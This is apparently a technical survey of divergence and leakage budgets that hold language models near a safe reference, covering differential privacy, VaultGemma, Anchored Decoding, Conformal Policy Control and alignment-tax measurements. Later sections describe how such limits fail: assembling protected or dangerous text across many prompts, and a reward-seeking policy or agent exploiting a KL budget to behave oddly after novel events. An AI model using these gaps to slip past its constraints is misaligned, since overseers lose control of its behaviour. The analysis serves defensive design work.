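This is Shannon's compression problem with one more constraint. The shortest description that meets a distortion limit is not always the most private one, because compression minimizes length regardless of which details reveal the secret S. A publisher who wants privacy should first release the parts of X that are unrelated to S, even if that takes a longer description.

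du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, drop the long database and consider a single release. An adversary holds a probability for each possible value of S and pays minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true one. Seeing U lowers their expected cost by exactly I(S;U). The publisher therefore solves

min I(S;U), subject to average distortion between X and U ≤ Δ.

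This is a convex program, meaning that any solution which no small change can improve is the best one overall. The unknowns are the probabilities p(u|x) of releasing u when the useful data are x. The average distortion is a weighted sum of these unknowns, and so are p(u|s) and p(u), the probabilities of releasing u for a given secret and overall. The leakage is

Σ p(s) p(u|s) ln [p(u|s) / p(u)],

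and a ln(a/b) is convex in a and b together. Mixing two release rules therefore never leaks more than the average of their leakages. For a lower limit, this means that a standard solver finds the true minimum, not merely the best rule anyone has thought of. But the solver needs the joint distribution of S and X, which du Pin Calmon and Fawaz assume that both the publisher and the adversary know.

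If the secret determines the useful data, I(S;U) equals I(X;U) and the problem becomes ordinary rate-distortion. Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, make the same point for identical useful and sensitive data. They call the problem uninteresting when the two are independent, because the publisher can release everything.

### When the secret is hazardous knowledge

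Now let S be the answer to a hazardous question, X the answer that a legitimate user wants, and U the model's response. If the response may leak at most L nats about S, then

I(X;U) ≤ I(S;U) + I(X;U|S) ≤ L + H(X|S).

The user can learn only what the leakage limit allows, plus whatever would remain unknown about X to someone who already knew S. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives a lower limit on the information withheld from the user:

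H(X) − I(X;U) ≥ I(X;S) − L.

If the two answers are independent, the limit is zero and the model can answer in full. If the hazardous answer determines the useful one, H(X|S) is zero and the user can learn no more than L nats. The loss is smaller when the useful answer determines the hazardous one but also contains much other information. For example, if X is eight independent coin tosses (5.55 nats) and S is the third toss, the model can report the other seven and withhold only 0.69 nats.

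*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound for language models. Its leakage measure counts only increases in an attacker's confidence in harmful answers, since a developer does not mind if the attacker becomes confident in a harmless one. This adds a term to the bound that lets a model be more useful if its responses steer attackers towards harmless conclusions. The bound takes the smallest value over all harmful questions and attackers, so a single hazard closely related to the user's question is enough to restrict the answer.

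One defence gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise a safe string, such as a blank. To meet the leakage limit, t must equal that limit divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question. If that worst case is 2 nats and the limit is 0.1, users get a real answer 5% of the time and lose 95% of the utility wherever the defence applies. Leakage can also add up across questions. At 0.1 nats each, fifty questions could leak 5 nats, which is more than the 3.00 nats needed to identify one of 20 candidates.

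Mutual information has the same weakness as KL divergence because both are averages. Suppose the secret has a million equally likely values, and a model reveals it completely in one response out of a thousand and nothing about it in the rest. The mutual information is only 0.014 nats. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz also define a maximum leakage, which considers only the most revealing output, and by that measure this model leaks 13.8 nats.

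### A two-bit example

Suppose a user asks whether a compound kills an insect pest (X), and the hazardous question is whether it is toxic to people (S). Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two differ with probability q. At q = 0 they always match, and at q = 0.5 they are independent.

Kalantari, Kosut and Sankar (2017), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints*, give the frontier for this case. If the released answer to the user's question is wrong with probability D, the smallest possible leakage is

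ln 2 − H(q + D) nats for D below 0.5 − q, and zero from there on.

The released answer differs from S with probability at most q + D. Because S is a fair coin, this sets a minimum on how much the answer reveals about S. A filter that sees both bits can reach that minimum by giving wrong answers only in some of the cases where X and S agree, so that every error also makes the answer less informative about S.

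A filter that sees only X does worse, because some of its errors turn an answer that differed from S into one that matches S. Its release differs from S with probability q + D − 2qD. The table compares the two filters. Accuracy is the probability that the released answer to the user's question is right.

| q | Leakage if every answer is right (nats) | Best accuracy at zero leakage, filter sees X and S | Best accuracy at zero leakage, filter sees only X | Best accuracy at 0.1 nats, filter sees X and S | Best accuracy at 0.1 nats, filter sees only X |
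|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.082 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A filter that sees only X must answer at random to achieve zero leakage, however weak the correlation, with a large loss of utility. Allowing 0.1 nats of leakage removes the whole loss at q = 0.3. A developer who cannot tell which answers are hazardous therefore has a strong reason to accept a small leakage, if one is tolerable.

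The filter that sees both bits can still leak information about S to an attacker who already knows X. Suppose q is 0.3 and the filter gives wrong answers 20% of the time, which brings its leakage to zero for a user who doesn't know X. An attacker who has tested the compound on insects knows X, so if the model's answer is wrong, the attacker can conclude that S equals X. The release leaks 0.08 nats to this attacker. Sankar and colleagues account for such side information by measuring the uncertainty that remains given both the release and what the user already knows. A refusal can reveal a secret in the same way if the model refuses only when the true answer is dangerous.

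The general limit is loose in this example. At q = 0.1 and a leakage of 0.1 nats, it requires the model to withhold at least 0.27 nats about X, but the rule with the best accuracy withholds 0.47 nats.

### Differential privacy and group privacy

Differential privacy does not require anyone to name a secret. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomized procedure M, such as training a model, is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set of outputs B,

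Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ B].

This limits the max-divergence between the two output distributions to ε nats. Either dataset may come first, so the limit applies in both directions. Language-model training usually satisfies a weaker version that adds a very small probability δ to the right-hand side.

If two datasets differ in two records, applying the inequality once for each record gives a factor of e^(2ε). For k records the factor is e^(kε), a property known as group privacy. Group privacy sets a lower limit on lost utility, because a procedure whose output barely changes when a few records change cannot capture information that only those records contain.

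Suppose k training records show which of 20 candidate answers is right, and changing those records would make any other candidate right instead. Say that training produces the right answer with probability a, whichever candidate that is. On any one of these datasets, each of the 19 wrong candidates must then have probability at least e^(−kε) a, because it is the right answer on a dataset k steps away. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

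a ≤ 1 / (1 + 19 e^(−kε)).

At ε = 2 with 20 candidates, the success rate is at most 0.28 if one record contains the fact, 0.74 if two do, and 0.96 if three do. With a million candidates, a success rate of 0.80 requires at least eight records. Differential privacy therefore rules out reliable learning of rare facts but not of common ones.

Facts shared by many records can still be secret. du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove that a differentially private procedure can leak any amount of information, because the records may be correlated. In their example, an analyst publishes a noisy count of the people with some property. If everyone knows that the true count is a multiple of 20, then at ε = 1 readers can recover it more than 99.99% of the time by rounding the published count to the nearest multiple. The leakage has no upper limit because the number of possible counts can be arbitrarily large. Similarly,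 a model trained with differential privacy can still learn hazardous knowledge in full if it appears in hundreds of papers.

### One fixed anchor instead of many neighbours

A safe-reference budget compares the deployed model with one model that the developer trusts. Differential privacy compares models trained on different datasets with one another, and none of them need be safe. It is also stricter at the same number of nats. In the running example, reaching a success rate of 0.80 takes 2.77 nats of max-divergence from the fixed reference, but 4.33 nats under differential privacy if one record contains the answer. Differential privacy also stops wrong answers from becoming too unlikely, because each is the right answer on some neighbouring dataset. A safe-reference budget limits only increases in probability, so an answer's probability can fall to zero.

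Differential privacy limits how far a model can move from a safe reference when that reference is a model trained without the hazardous records. If a recipe for a poison appears in a single record, ε-differential privacy keeps the trained model within ε nats of the reference, with output probabilities taken over the randomness of both training and sampling. If the recipe appears in k records, the bound is kε. At ε = 2, seven records give a bound of 14 nats, which is loose enough to let an output with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference become certain.

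Near access-freeness, the copyright criterion of Vyas and colleagues, also uses models trained without the protected work as references, but it limits only the model's outputs, not what its weights contain.

### What private training has cost

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter model whose entire initial training was differentially private. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, Google, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team used DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on each update and then adds random noise. Each update averaged over about 518,000 sequences to reduce the effect of the noise.

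The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which the team treats as its non-private counterpart, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The benchmarks cover school science (ARC-Easy), plausible text continuations (HellaSwag), social situations (SIQA) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
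| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest gap, 28.5 points, is in recalling facts. Overall, the team estimates that VaultGemma is roughly five years behind non-private models. But they found no memorized text when they prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training samples, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorized some.

Gemma 3 and VaultGemma were trained on different data, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which had the same data mixture as VaultGemma but about twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 2 2B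 50.3% and Gemma 3 1B 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles are newer than the model and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

Private fine-tuning reduces performance less in absolute terms, because the model keeps what it learned earlier. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. Privacy removed most or all of the gain on AI topics that the original model could not have known. The model's score on those topics rose from 32.9 to 37.7 without privacy, but only to 33.8 at ε = 16, and it fell to 31.6 at ε = 8. On older topics, they found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning.

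### Theoretical limit or training method?

Most of this cost seems to come from the training method. At ε = 2, group privacy allows a model to learn a fact with a million possible answers from eight sequences, and VaultGemma's 13-trillion-token dataset presumably mentions the subjects of most trivia questions far more than eight times. VaultGemma's guarantee also covers blanking a sequence rather than replacing it with another, so the ceilings are at least as high as they would be under replacement.

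The scaling laws behind VaultGemma point the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with many levels of noise. They note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to tell whether a record was in the training data. Group privacy rules out practically nothing at that level. Yet the noise still affected training at ε = 1,000, where the best ratio of training data to model size was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to that of ordinary training.

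They also found that better choices of model size, batch size and training length could cut computation by a factor of 5 to 100 at similar privacy and utility. At 10^22 operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. So a good deal of the overhead that earlier work measured for private training was avoidable.

They found that with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, extra computation stops helping beyond about 10^20 operations. This plateau may not be a fundamental limit, because it is a property of DP-SGD, which they used in every private run. It also rises with more data or a looser privacy budget. They leave better privacy mechanisms to future work.

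Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur before a model can learn it through private training. They trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 it learned nothing even from 60. Group privacy at ε = 13 would allow a model to pick a fact found in a single record from 20 candidates with near certainty. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for large models, because the facts filled only 580 sentences per pass and private training works much better with very large batches.

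None of this proves that a better method could close the whole gap. The group-privacy limit applies to one fact at a time, and a model that has to learn many things at once may face stricter limits. Still, it would be a mistake to treat VaultGemma's measured tax of 28.5 points on TriviaQA as the smallest possible at ε = 2.

### What a developer has to assume about the secret

The group-privacy limit applies directly to a safety constraint when the safe reference is a model trained without the hazardous records. The developer needs to know how many hazardous records there are, but not what they reveal or how that relates to useful knowledge. If the reference is some other model, such as a small one trained on vetted text, there are no neighbouring datasets to chain together, and the reference's success rate determines the upper limit.

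The leakage frontier applies only if the reference's answers do not depend on S. The identity linking KL divergence to mutual information then holds with S in place of the prompt, so a model within K nats of the reference leaks at most K nats about S. It must therefore withhold at least I(X;S) − K nats about the useful answer. Calculating this loss also requires the joint distribution of hazardous and useful answers, which is hard to estimate for a field like virology.

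A capable base model trained on the hazardous material fails the condition, because a deployed model can have zero divergence from it and still leak all of S.

A leakage limit does not keep a model close to a safe reference, since a model that gives every user the same harmful answer leaks nothing about S. A developer who replaces a divergence budget with a leakage limit assumes that the only harm to prevent is the transfer of particular knowledge.

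## What happens when a real model is held near a safe reference?

Most working systems of this kind aim to stop a model from copying protected text. Copyright is a convenient test case because the safe reference is easy to define. It can be a model that has never seen the protected text, since such a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce it.

### References that lack one work

Vyas and colleagues call a model near access-free if, on every prompt, its outputs stay within a fixed divergence of those of a reference model trained without access to the protected work. Training a separate reference for each work would be impractical, so they split the training data in two and train one model on each part. If a work appears in only one part, the model trained on the other part can serve as its reference.

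The deployed model then has to stay close to both models at once. With q₁ and q₂ for the two models, the version for max-divergence gives each answer the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales:

p(y) = min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} / Z.

Z is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the models. The combined model makes no answer more than 1/Z times as likely as either original model does, so its max-divergence from each is at most ln(1/Z). The version for KL divergence replaces the smaller probability with the square root of the product of the two probabilities.

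Suppose two models each recite a different memorized novel half the time and otherwise write ordinary text in the same way. Each novel has zero probability under the model that didn't memorize it, so the combined model never recites either. Ordinary text becomes twice as likely, so the combined model diverges from each original by 0.69 nats.

This protection sacrifices little capability, because each reference lacks only part of the data and is otherwise about as capable as the model it constrains. Vyas and colleagues tested the method with two 350-million-parameter language models trained on separate parts of a web-text dataset. The original models had a prediction loss of 3.20, while the combined model had a lower, and therefore better, loss of 3.16 with the minimum and 3.13 with the square root, perhaps because combining two models averages out some of their errors. These results compare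 the combined model with models trained on one part of the data, not with a model trained on all of it.

They also tried the idea on small images. They trained a model on a set containing many copies of two pictures, and it often reproduced them. They then rejected any output more than 2^500 times as likely under this model as under either reference. This removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images sampled afterwards was a copy.

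The resulting max-divergence bound is just under 501 bits, or 347 nats. A bound that large would be useless against a harmful output that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. But Vyas and colleagues estimate that a reference would produce an exact copy of any particular image of this kind with a probability of about 2^−7,680. Multiplying that by 2^501 still leaves the probability below 2^−7,000.

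### How Anchored Decoding works

He and colleagues use a single, much weaker reference for all protected works: a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Their method, Anchored Decoding, combines this safe model with a large "risky" model as the answer is being written, without further training. For each token, it looks for the distribution p that solves

minimize KL(p‖risky), subject to KL(p‖safe) ≤ k_t,

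where k_t is the budget for that token. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models:

p(y) ∝ safe(y)^(1−w) × risky(y)^w.

To see why, suppose we minimize KL(p‖risky) + λ KL(p‖safe), where λ sets the penalty for diverging from the safe model. Collecting the logarithms turns this sum into (1 + λ) times the KL divergence of p from the geometric mean with w = 1/(1 + λ), plus a constant, so the sum is smallest when p equals that mean. The method numerically finds the largest w that keeps p within the budget. If the risky model is already within the budget, w is 1 and the method changes nothing.

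The geometric mean also lies on a reward–KL frontier. It is the safe model reweighted by a reward equal to ln(risky/safe). The reward is high for any text that is much more probable under the risky model than under the safe model, whether it is a correct date or a memorized sentence.

In the running example, a budget of 1 nat allows the geometric mean to put a weight of about 0.73 on the capable model. The success rate is then 0.556, the highest any method can achieve under that budget. Suppose the capable model gives the harmful output 1% of the time. The geometric mean gives it about 0.12% of the time, compared with 0.67% if the developer sampled from the capable model on 67% of questions. But 0.12% is still more than a thousand times the reference's rate.

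He and colleagues also derive a version for max-divergence. It gives each token a probability equal to the smaller of c × risky(y) and e^k × safe(y), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the running example, allowing 1 nat of max-divergence keeps the probability of the harmful output below 3 in a million but limits the success rate to 0.136. In their experiments, this version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

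The two models agree on many tokens and disagree sharply on a few, so giving every token an equal share of the answer's budget would be wasteful. Anchored Decoding therefore carries unused budget forward to later tokens. With an allowance of 1 nat per token and 0.2 nats used on each of the first three, the fourth token can use up to 3.4 nats.

The method also subtracts a "prefix debt" at the start. It compares the two models' probabilities for each prompt token and averages the five largest log ratios in the risky model's favor. A high average suggests that the risky model has memorized the prompt. With a debt of 6 nats and an allowance of 1 nat per token, the first six tokens come from the safe model alone. This helps because copying usually begins near the start of an answer, and an answer whose first six tokens differ from the original is less likely to return to it. Removing either the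 banking or the debt worsened the trade-off between copying and usefulness.

### How much capability the model kept

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models. The safe models were TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, and Comma, with 7 billion. The risky models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. To measure copying, they gave the models excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the real text on six measures of overlap. They calculated how much of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model each method closed.

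They measured usefulness by fluency and factuality. A language model graded the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. The models also wrote short biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker compared each claim with web search results. The factuality score is the fraction of claims the search results supported.

The table shows the results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, with answers of up to 200 tokens. The last column shows the average reduction across the six overlap measures.

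| Budget per token (nats) | Budget per answer (nats) | Factuality | Fluency | Copying gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | 0.09 | 3.02 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.10 | 3.14 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.24 | 3.52 | over 99% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.43 | 3.77 | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 0.48 | 3.86 | over 99% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.52 | 3.93 | 98% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.53 | 4.01 | 94% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 4.02 | 80% |
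| 10 | 2,000 | 0.54 | 4.02 | 55% |
| Llama alone | no limit | 0.52 | 4.04 | 0% |

He and colleagues highlight the best scores each method achieved while closing at least 75% of the gap. Anchored Decoding scored 0.53 for factuality and 4.02 for fluency, at 5 nats per token. Llama alone scored 0.52 and 4.04, so the loss of capability was too small to measure. The best competing method, TokenSwap, scored 0.44 and 3.77. CP-Fuse, which balances two models and was designed for equally capable ones, scored only 0.20 for factuality with this unequal pair.

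Llama loses little capability at 5 nats per token because the constraint has no effect on most tokens. In the sample answers that He and colleagues plot, even a budget of 3 nats rarely changes Llama's output. The method probably reduces copying at these settings by intervening at the few tokens where Llama starts to reproduce memorized text, especially early in the answer.

Smaller budgets reduce factuality. At 1.5 nats per token, factuality was 0.48, which is still nine tenths of the way from the safe model's score to Llama's, and the copying was almost indistinguishable from the safe model's. At 0.5 nats, factuality fell to 0.24. As the budget grew, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people and slowly for obscure ones. The method does not distinguish between a memorized sentence and a fact that Llama has learned but TinyComma has not.

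The model did well on other tasks at 1.5 nats per token. It solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 1.8% for TinyComma. The binary KL inequality requires only 1.28 nats per program for this improvement over TinyComma, less than the 1.5 nats allowed for a single token. In practice the method needs far more, because Llama also differs from TinyComma in wording and style, and the geometric mean uses budget on those differences too.

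### What a budget of 1,000 nats guarantees

Whether a budget limits copying depends on how unlikely the protected text is under the safe model. Suppose the safe model is a small one that assigns each token of an unfamiliar novel a probability of about one in 20, which is a surprisal of about 3 nats. A 200-token passage then has a probability of about e^−600, and a model certain to output it would use about 600 nats of the budget. With a budget of 1,000 nats, a model could recite the whole passage every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

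At 1.5 nats per token, the budget for the answer is 300 nats. A KL limit of that size would still let the model recite the passage half the time, but a max-divergence limit of 300 nats would keep the probability of recitation below e^−300, or about one in 10^130.

Banking weakens even that protection for shorter passages. If the two models agree on the first 150 tokens, the method can bank as much as 225 nats, which is more than the 150 nats needed to recite a protected passage of 50 tokens.

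The measurements are therefore better evidence of protection than the guarantee is. At 5 nats per token, 5.6% of the continuations shared a large fraction of their words with the original, compared with 27.3% for Llama alone. But the prompts were ordinary excerpts, so the measurements don't show how well the method would resist a determined attacker, which is the case where the guarantee would matter most.

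He and colleagues suggest that the same method could enforce safety policies. Budgets that suit copyright would be much too large for that purpose. Exact copying is extremely rare under the safe model because it requires one particular sequence of words. A model can word harmful advice in countless ways, so the total probability of such advice is much higher.

The smallest budget in the table is 20 nats per answer. That is more than the 13.8 nats needed to make the running example's harmful output certain, yet at that budget the model was hardly more factual than the safe model alone. Anchored Decoding might still reduce harmful answers in practice, as it reduced copying, but a developer would have to test whether it does.

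### Choosing the limit from the safe model's own data

A developer usually knows what level of risk is acceptable, but not how many nats of divergence from the safe policy that level allows. Prinster and colleagues propose Conformal Policy Control, a method for deriving the limit from the acceptable risk. The user sets a tolerance α for the average loss, such as the share of answers that break a rule. The method then uses records of the safe policy's past behavior to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it.

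The method limits the new policy π by capping its probabilities at β times those of the safe policy π₀:

π_β(y) ∝ min{π(y), β π₀(y)}.

A small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy unchanged. To sample from π_β, the system draws an answer from the new policy, keeps it with probability min{1, β π₀(y)/π(y)}, and otherwise draws another.

Rescaling raises the true limit above β. With β = 1 in the running example, the right answer has probability 0.05 before rescaling, and the wrong answers keep their total of 0.20. After rescaling, the success rate is 0.20. This is four times the safe reference's rate, so the max-divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, rather than zero.

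The method reweights the recorded answers to estimate the risk of a given β without deploying π_β. If π_β gives an answer three times as often as the safe policy did, that answer's loss counts three times. The method adds an allowance for the next answer, set at the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It then raises β in steps from the safest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds α.

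The order of the search matters. Testing every β and keeping the most ambitious one that looks safe would favor values whose risk the data happened to understate. Starting from the safe end reduces this bias but does not remove it. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. The computer can only approximate the exact weights in the theorem. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, and it assumes that future prompts resemble past ones.

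This approach suits common, moderate harms better than rare, severe ones. In the running example, a success rate of 0.80 makes the right answer 16 times as likely as it is under the reference. With 10,000 recorded answers, the allowance for the next answer by itself adds about 16/10,016, or 0.16%, to the estimated risk. Certifying a harm rate of 16 in a million would take at least a million records. A developer who already knows the reference's rate of harm can get the same harm rate directly from the max-divergence bound.

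In one of their three main experiments, Prinster and colleagues tested a related method on medical question answering. This method filters out doubtful claims and doesn't use a reference policy. It kept the share of false claims at or below the chosen level and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

In another experiment, a program chose which data to learn from next, using three datasets about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. Some choices broke an artificial rule. The method kept the violation rate at the 20% target while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.

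In the third, a small language model searched for better sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design. Many possible sequences were infeasible, meaning they broke the simulation's rules and were useless. Without a constraint, more than 80% of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final sequences than no constraint, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

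A constraint that improves performance is consistent with the lower bounds on capability loss, which compare the unconstrained model with the best policy inside the budget. Here the unconstrained model was far from the best available policy because training had pushed it towards sequences that did not work. The safe policy had learned from feasible examples, so staying near it corrected some of that error.

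### Copying without breaking the limit

Limiting each answer does not limit what a user can assemble from many answers. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can be near access-free and still let users copy its training data word for word.

Suppose a model has stored a novel as a string of zeros and ones and gives any digit a user requests. A reference trained without the novel can only guess, so it gives the correct digit with probability one half. The max-divergence on every prompt is ln 2 nats (about 0.69), or one bit, so the model satisfies a one-bit budget. Yet a user who asks for the digits in order gets the exact text. A 200-token passage has about 800 characters, so at eight digits per character it takes 6,400 prompts. An eight-bit budget would allow a full character per prompt, reducing the total to 800.

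The user in this example doesn't need to know anything about the novel. Cohen calls such a model tainted and argues that any serious definition of copyright protection has to exclude it.

Cohen proves that, for a suitably chosen training method, one prompt can defeat the algorithm that takes the smaller of two probabilities. The proof builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke. The prompt contains only the protected work's ideas, which copyright law lets anyone use.

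The weakness is in the rescaling. Suppose q₁ was trained on the protected work and, when given a summary of its ideas, always outputs the work verbatim. The other model, q₂, was not trained on the work and gives every possible text the same tiny probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every text except the protected work. Rescaling raises that one tiny probability to 1, so the combined model always outputs the work.

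The algorithm's guarantee still holds. It limits the max-divergence to at most ln(1/Z), but Z is tiny here, so the limit is enormous. A developer could check Z on each prompt and refuse to answer when it was too small. That would stop the single-prompt attack but not the one that collects a digit at a time.

Both proofs use training methods designed to fail, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces models that output novels digit by digit. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. The evidence from real attacks is mixed. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi got image models to reproduce particular works by prompting them repeatedly, but they attacked a protection somewhat different from Vyas and colleagues' algorithm.

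Cohen proposes a definition that covers the user's whole interaction with the model. It compares the real world with a "clean room", where the developer trained the model without the protected work or anything derived from it. If a user would be very unlikely to copy the work in the clean room, they must also be unlikely to copy it in the real world. Differential privacy meets this definition if the developer has removed duplicates, so that each protected work affects only one training record. The limit then applies to the trained model itself, so sending more prompts does not weaken it.

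A user could collect a dangerous procedure in small pieces in the same way. To prevent this, a developer would need a budget for everything that one user receives, and would have to recognize that user across accounts.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

A developer can build a safe reference for copyright by leaving the protected work out of the training data. Many other harms have no such method. The developer may trust certain people to act well, but can only train a model to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that using the imitation as the reference, instead of the people themselves, can remove most of the protection in new situations. Their experiment with a silent teacher also showed how an agent can exploit a divergence budget.

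The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that learns better than any real one. The imitator predicts the trusted person's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might be producing them. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs lose weight when they predict badly.

Suppose an event occurs for the first time. The theorem shows that, for any target below the maximum expected reward, some policy exceeds the target while staying close to the imitator. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most a constant plus 0.69 nats for each bit needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target. If the event and the reward function are simple, a policy can therefore seek reward almost without restraint and stay within a small KL limit.

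The proof relies on modifying any program that predicts the trusted person accurately so that it predicts the same actions until the new event and pure reward-seeking afterwards. If the modification takes 20 more bits to describe, the modified program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Since the event has never happened, both programs have predicted every past action equally well, so past data can't change the ratio between their weights.

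The same applies to every other program that fits the data. Together, the modified programs keep about a millionth of the total weight. When the event occurs, the imitator gives reward-seeking a probability of at least one in a million. A policy that then seeks reward every time has a divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9 nats.

Replacing KL divergence with max-divergence does not help here. The imitator gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least a millionth of the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the log ratio of the two probabilities never exceeds 13.9 nats. The policy therefore also satisfies a max-divergence limit of that size. The problem is that the reference gives too much probability to actions that the trusted person would never take.

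More data does not remove the problem either, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How much this matters in practice depends on constants that nobody has measured. The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration. If describing the event and the reward took 1,000 bits, the theorem would apply only to budgets above about 693 nats. It would then cover the 1,000 nats per answer in the Anchored Decoding experiments, but not a budget of 10 nats. Real language models are also not weighted averages of all programs, though they too have to generalize from past data to new situations.

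The experiment with the silent teacher is suggestive evidence that a base model leaves room for simple, odd behavior. Silence is easy to describe, and a budget of 20 nats (29 bits) was enough for the agent to adopt it. The experiment does not show that an agent would use that room for something dangerous. The agent's silence did no harm, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show exactly the failure they predict.

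### A more cautious reference

As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their cautious imitator keeps all the programs with enough weight to be plausible descriptions of the trusted person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these programs assigns to it, instead of averaging over programs. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the trusted person for help.

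If two plausible programs both predict that the person would take an ordinary action 90% of the time, the imitator gives that action a probability of 0.9. After a new event, one program predicts the ordinary action and the other predicts reward-seeking. Each action has a low probability under one of the programs, so the imitator almost always asks for help.

If one of the plausible programs describes the trusted person correctly, any policy within K nats of the cautious imitator is also within K nats of that person. This is because the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so replacing the imitator's probabilities with the person's cannot raise any of the log ratios.

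Vyas and colleagues also take the smallest probability, in their case to suppress memorized text. But while the cautious imitator uses the leftover probability to ask for help, their algorithm spreads it over the remaining answers, which can turn a tiny chance of reciting a protected work into a certainty.

The system then loses some capability because it has to stop and ask for help. Keeping more programs makes it more likely that the correct one is among them, but it also makes disagreement more likely, so the system asks more often. The proposal is still theoretical because no computer can evaluate every possible program. A practical version would need a set of models that is small enough to evaluate and reliably includes a good description of the trusted person.

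## How large is the measured alignment tax, and what does it record?

Most alignment training changes a capable model's weights without a hard limit on how far its outputs may move from the original model's. For open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the effect on capability ranges from small gains to losses of more than 50 points on a single benchmark. The size of the alignment tax depends at least as much on the training method as on how much safer the model becomes.

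### The first measurements

Askell and colleagues tried a very mild method that changes no weights, placing a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each question. On two sets of Python problems, the prompt lowered the scores of their smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

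Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to give answers that people prefer. The resulting model, InstructGPT, scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of plausible text continuations (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Mixing some text like GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses but did not remove them. Human graders preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so by their measure of utility there was no alignment tax.

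These losses came from training the model to follow instructions. They had little to do with refusing harmful requests, because Ouyang and colleagues let the model comply when a user asked for something harmful.

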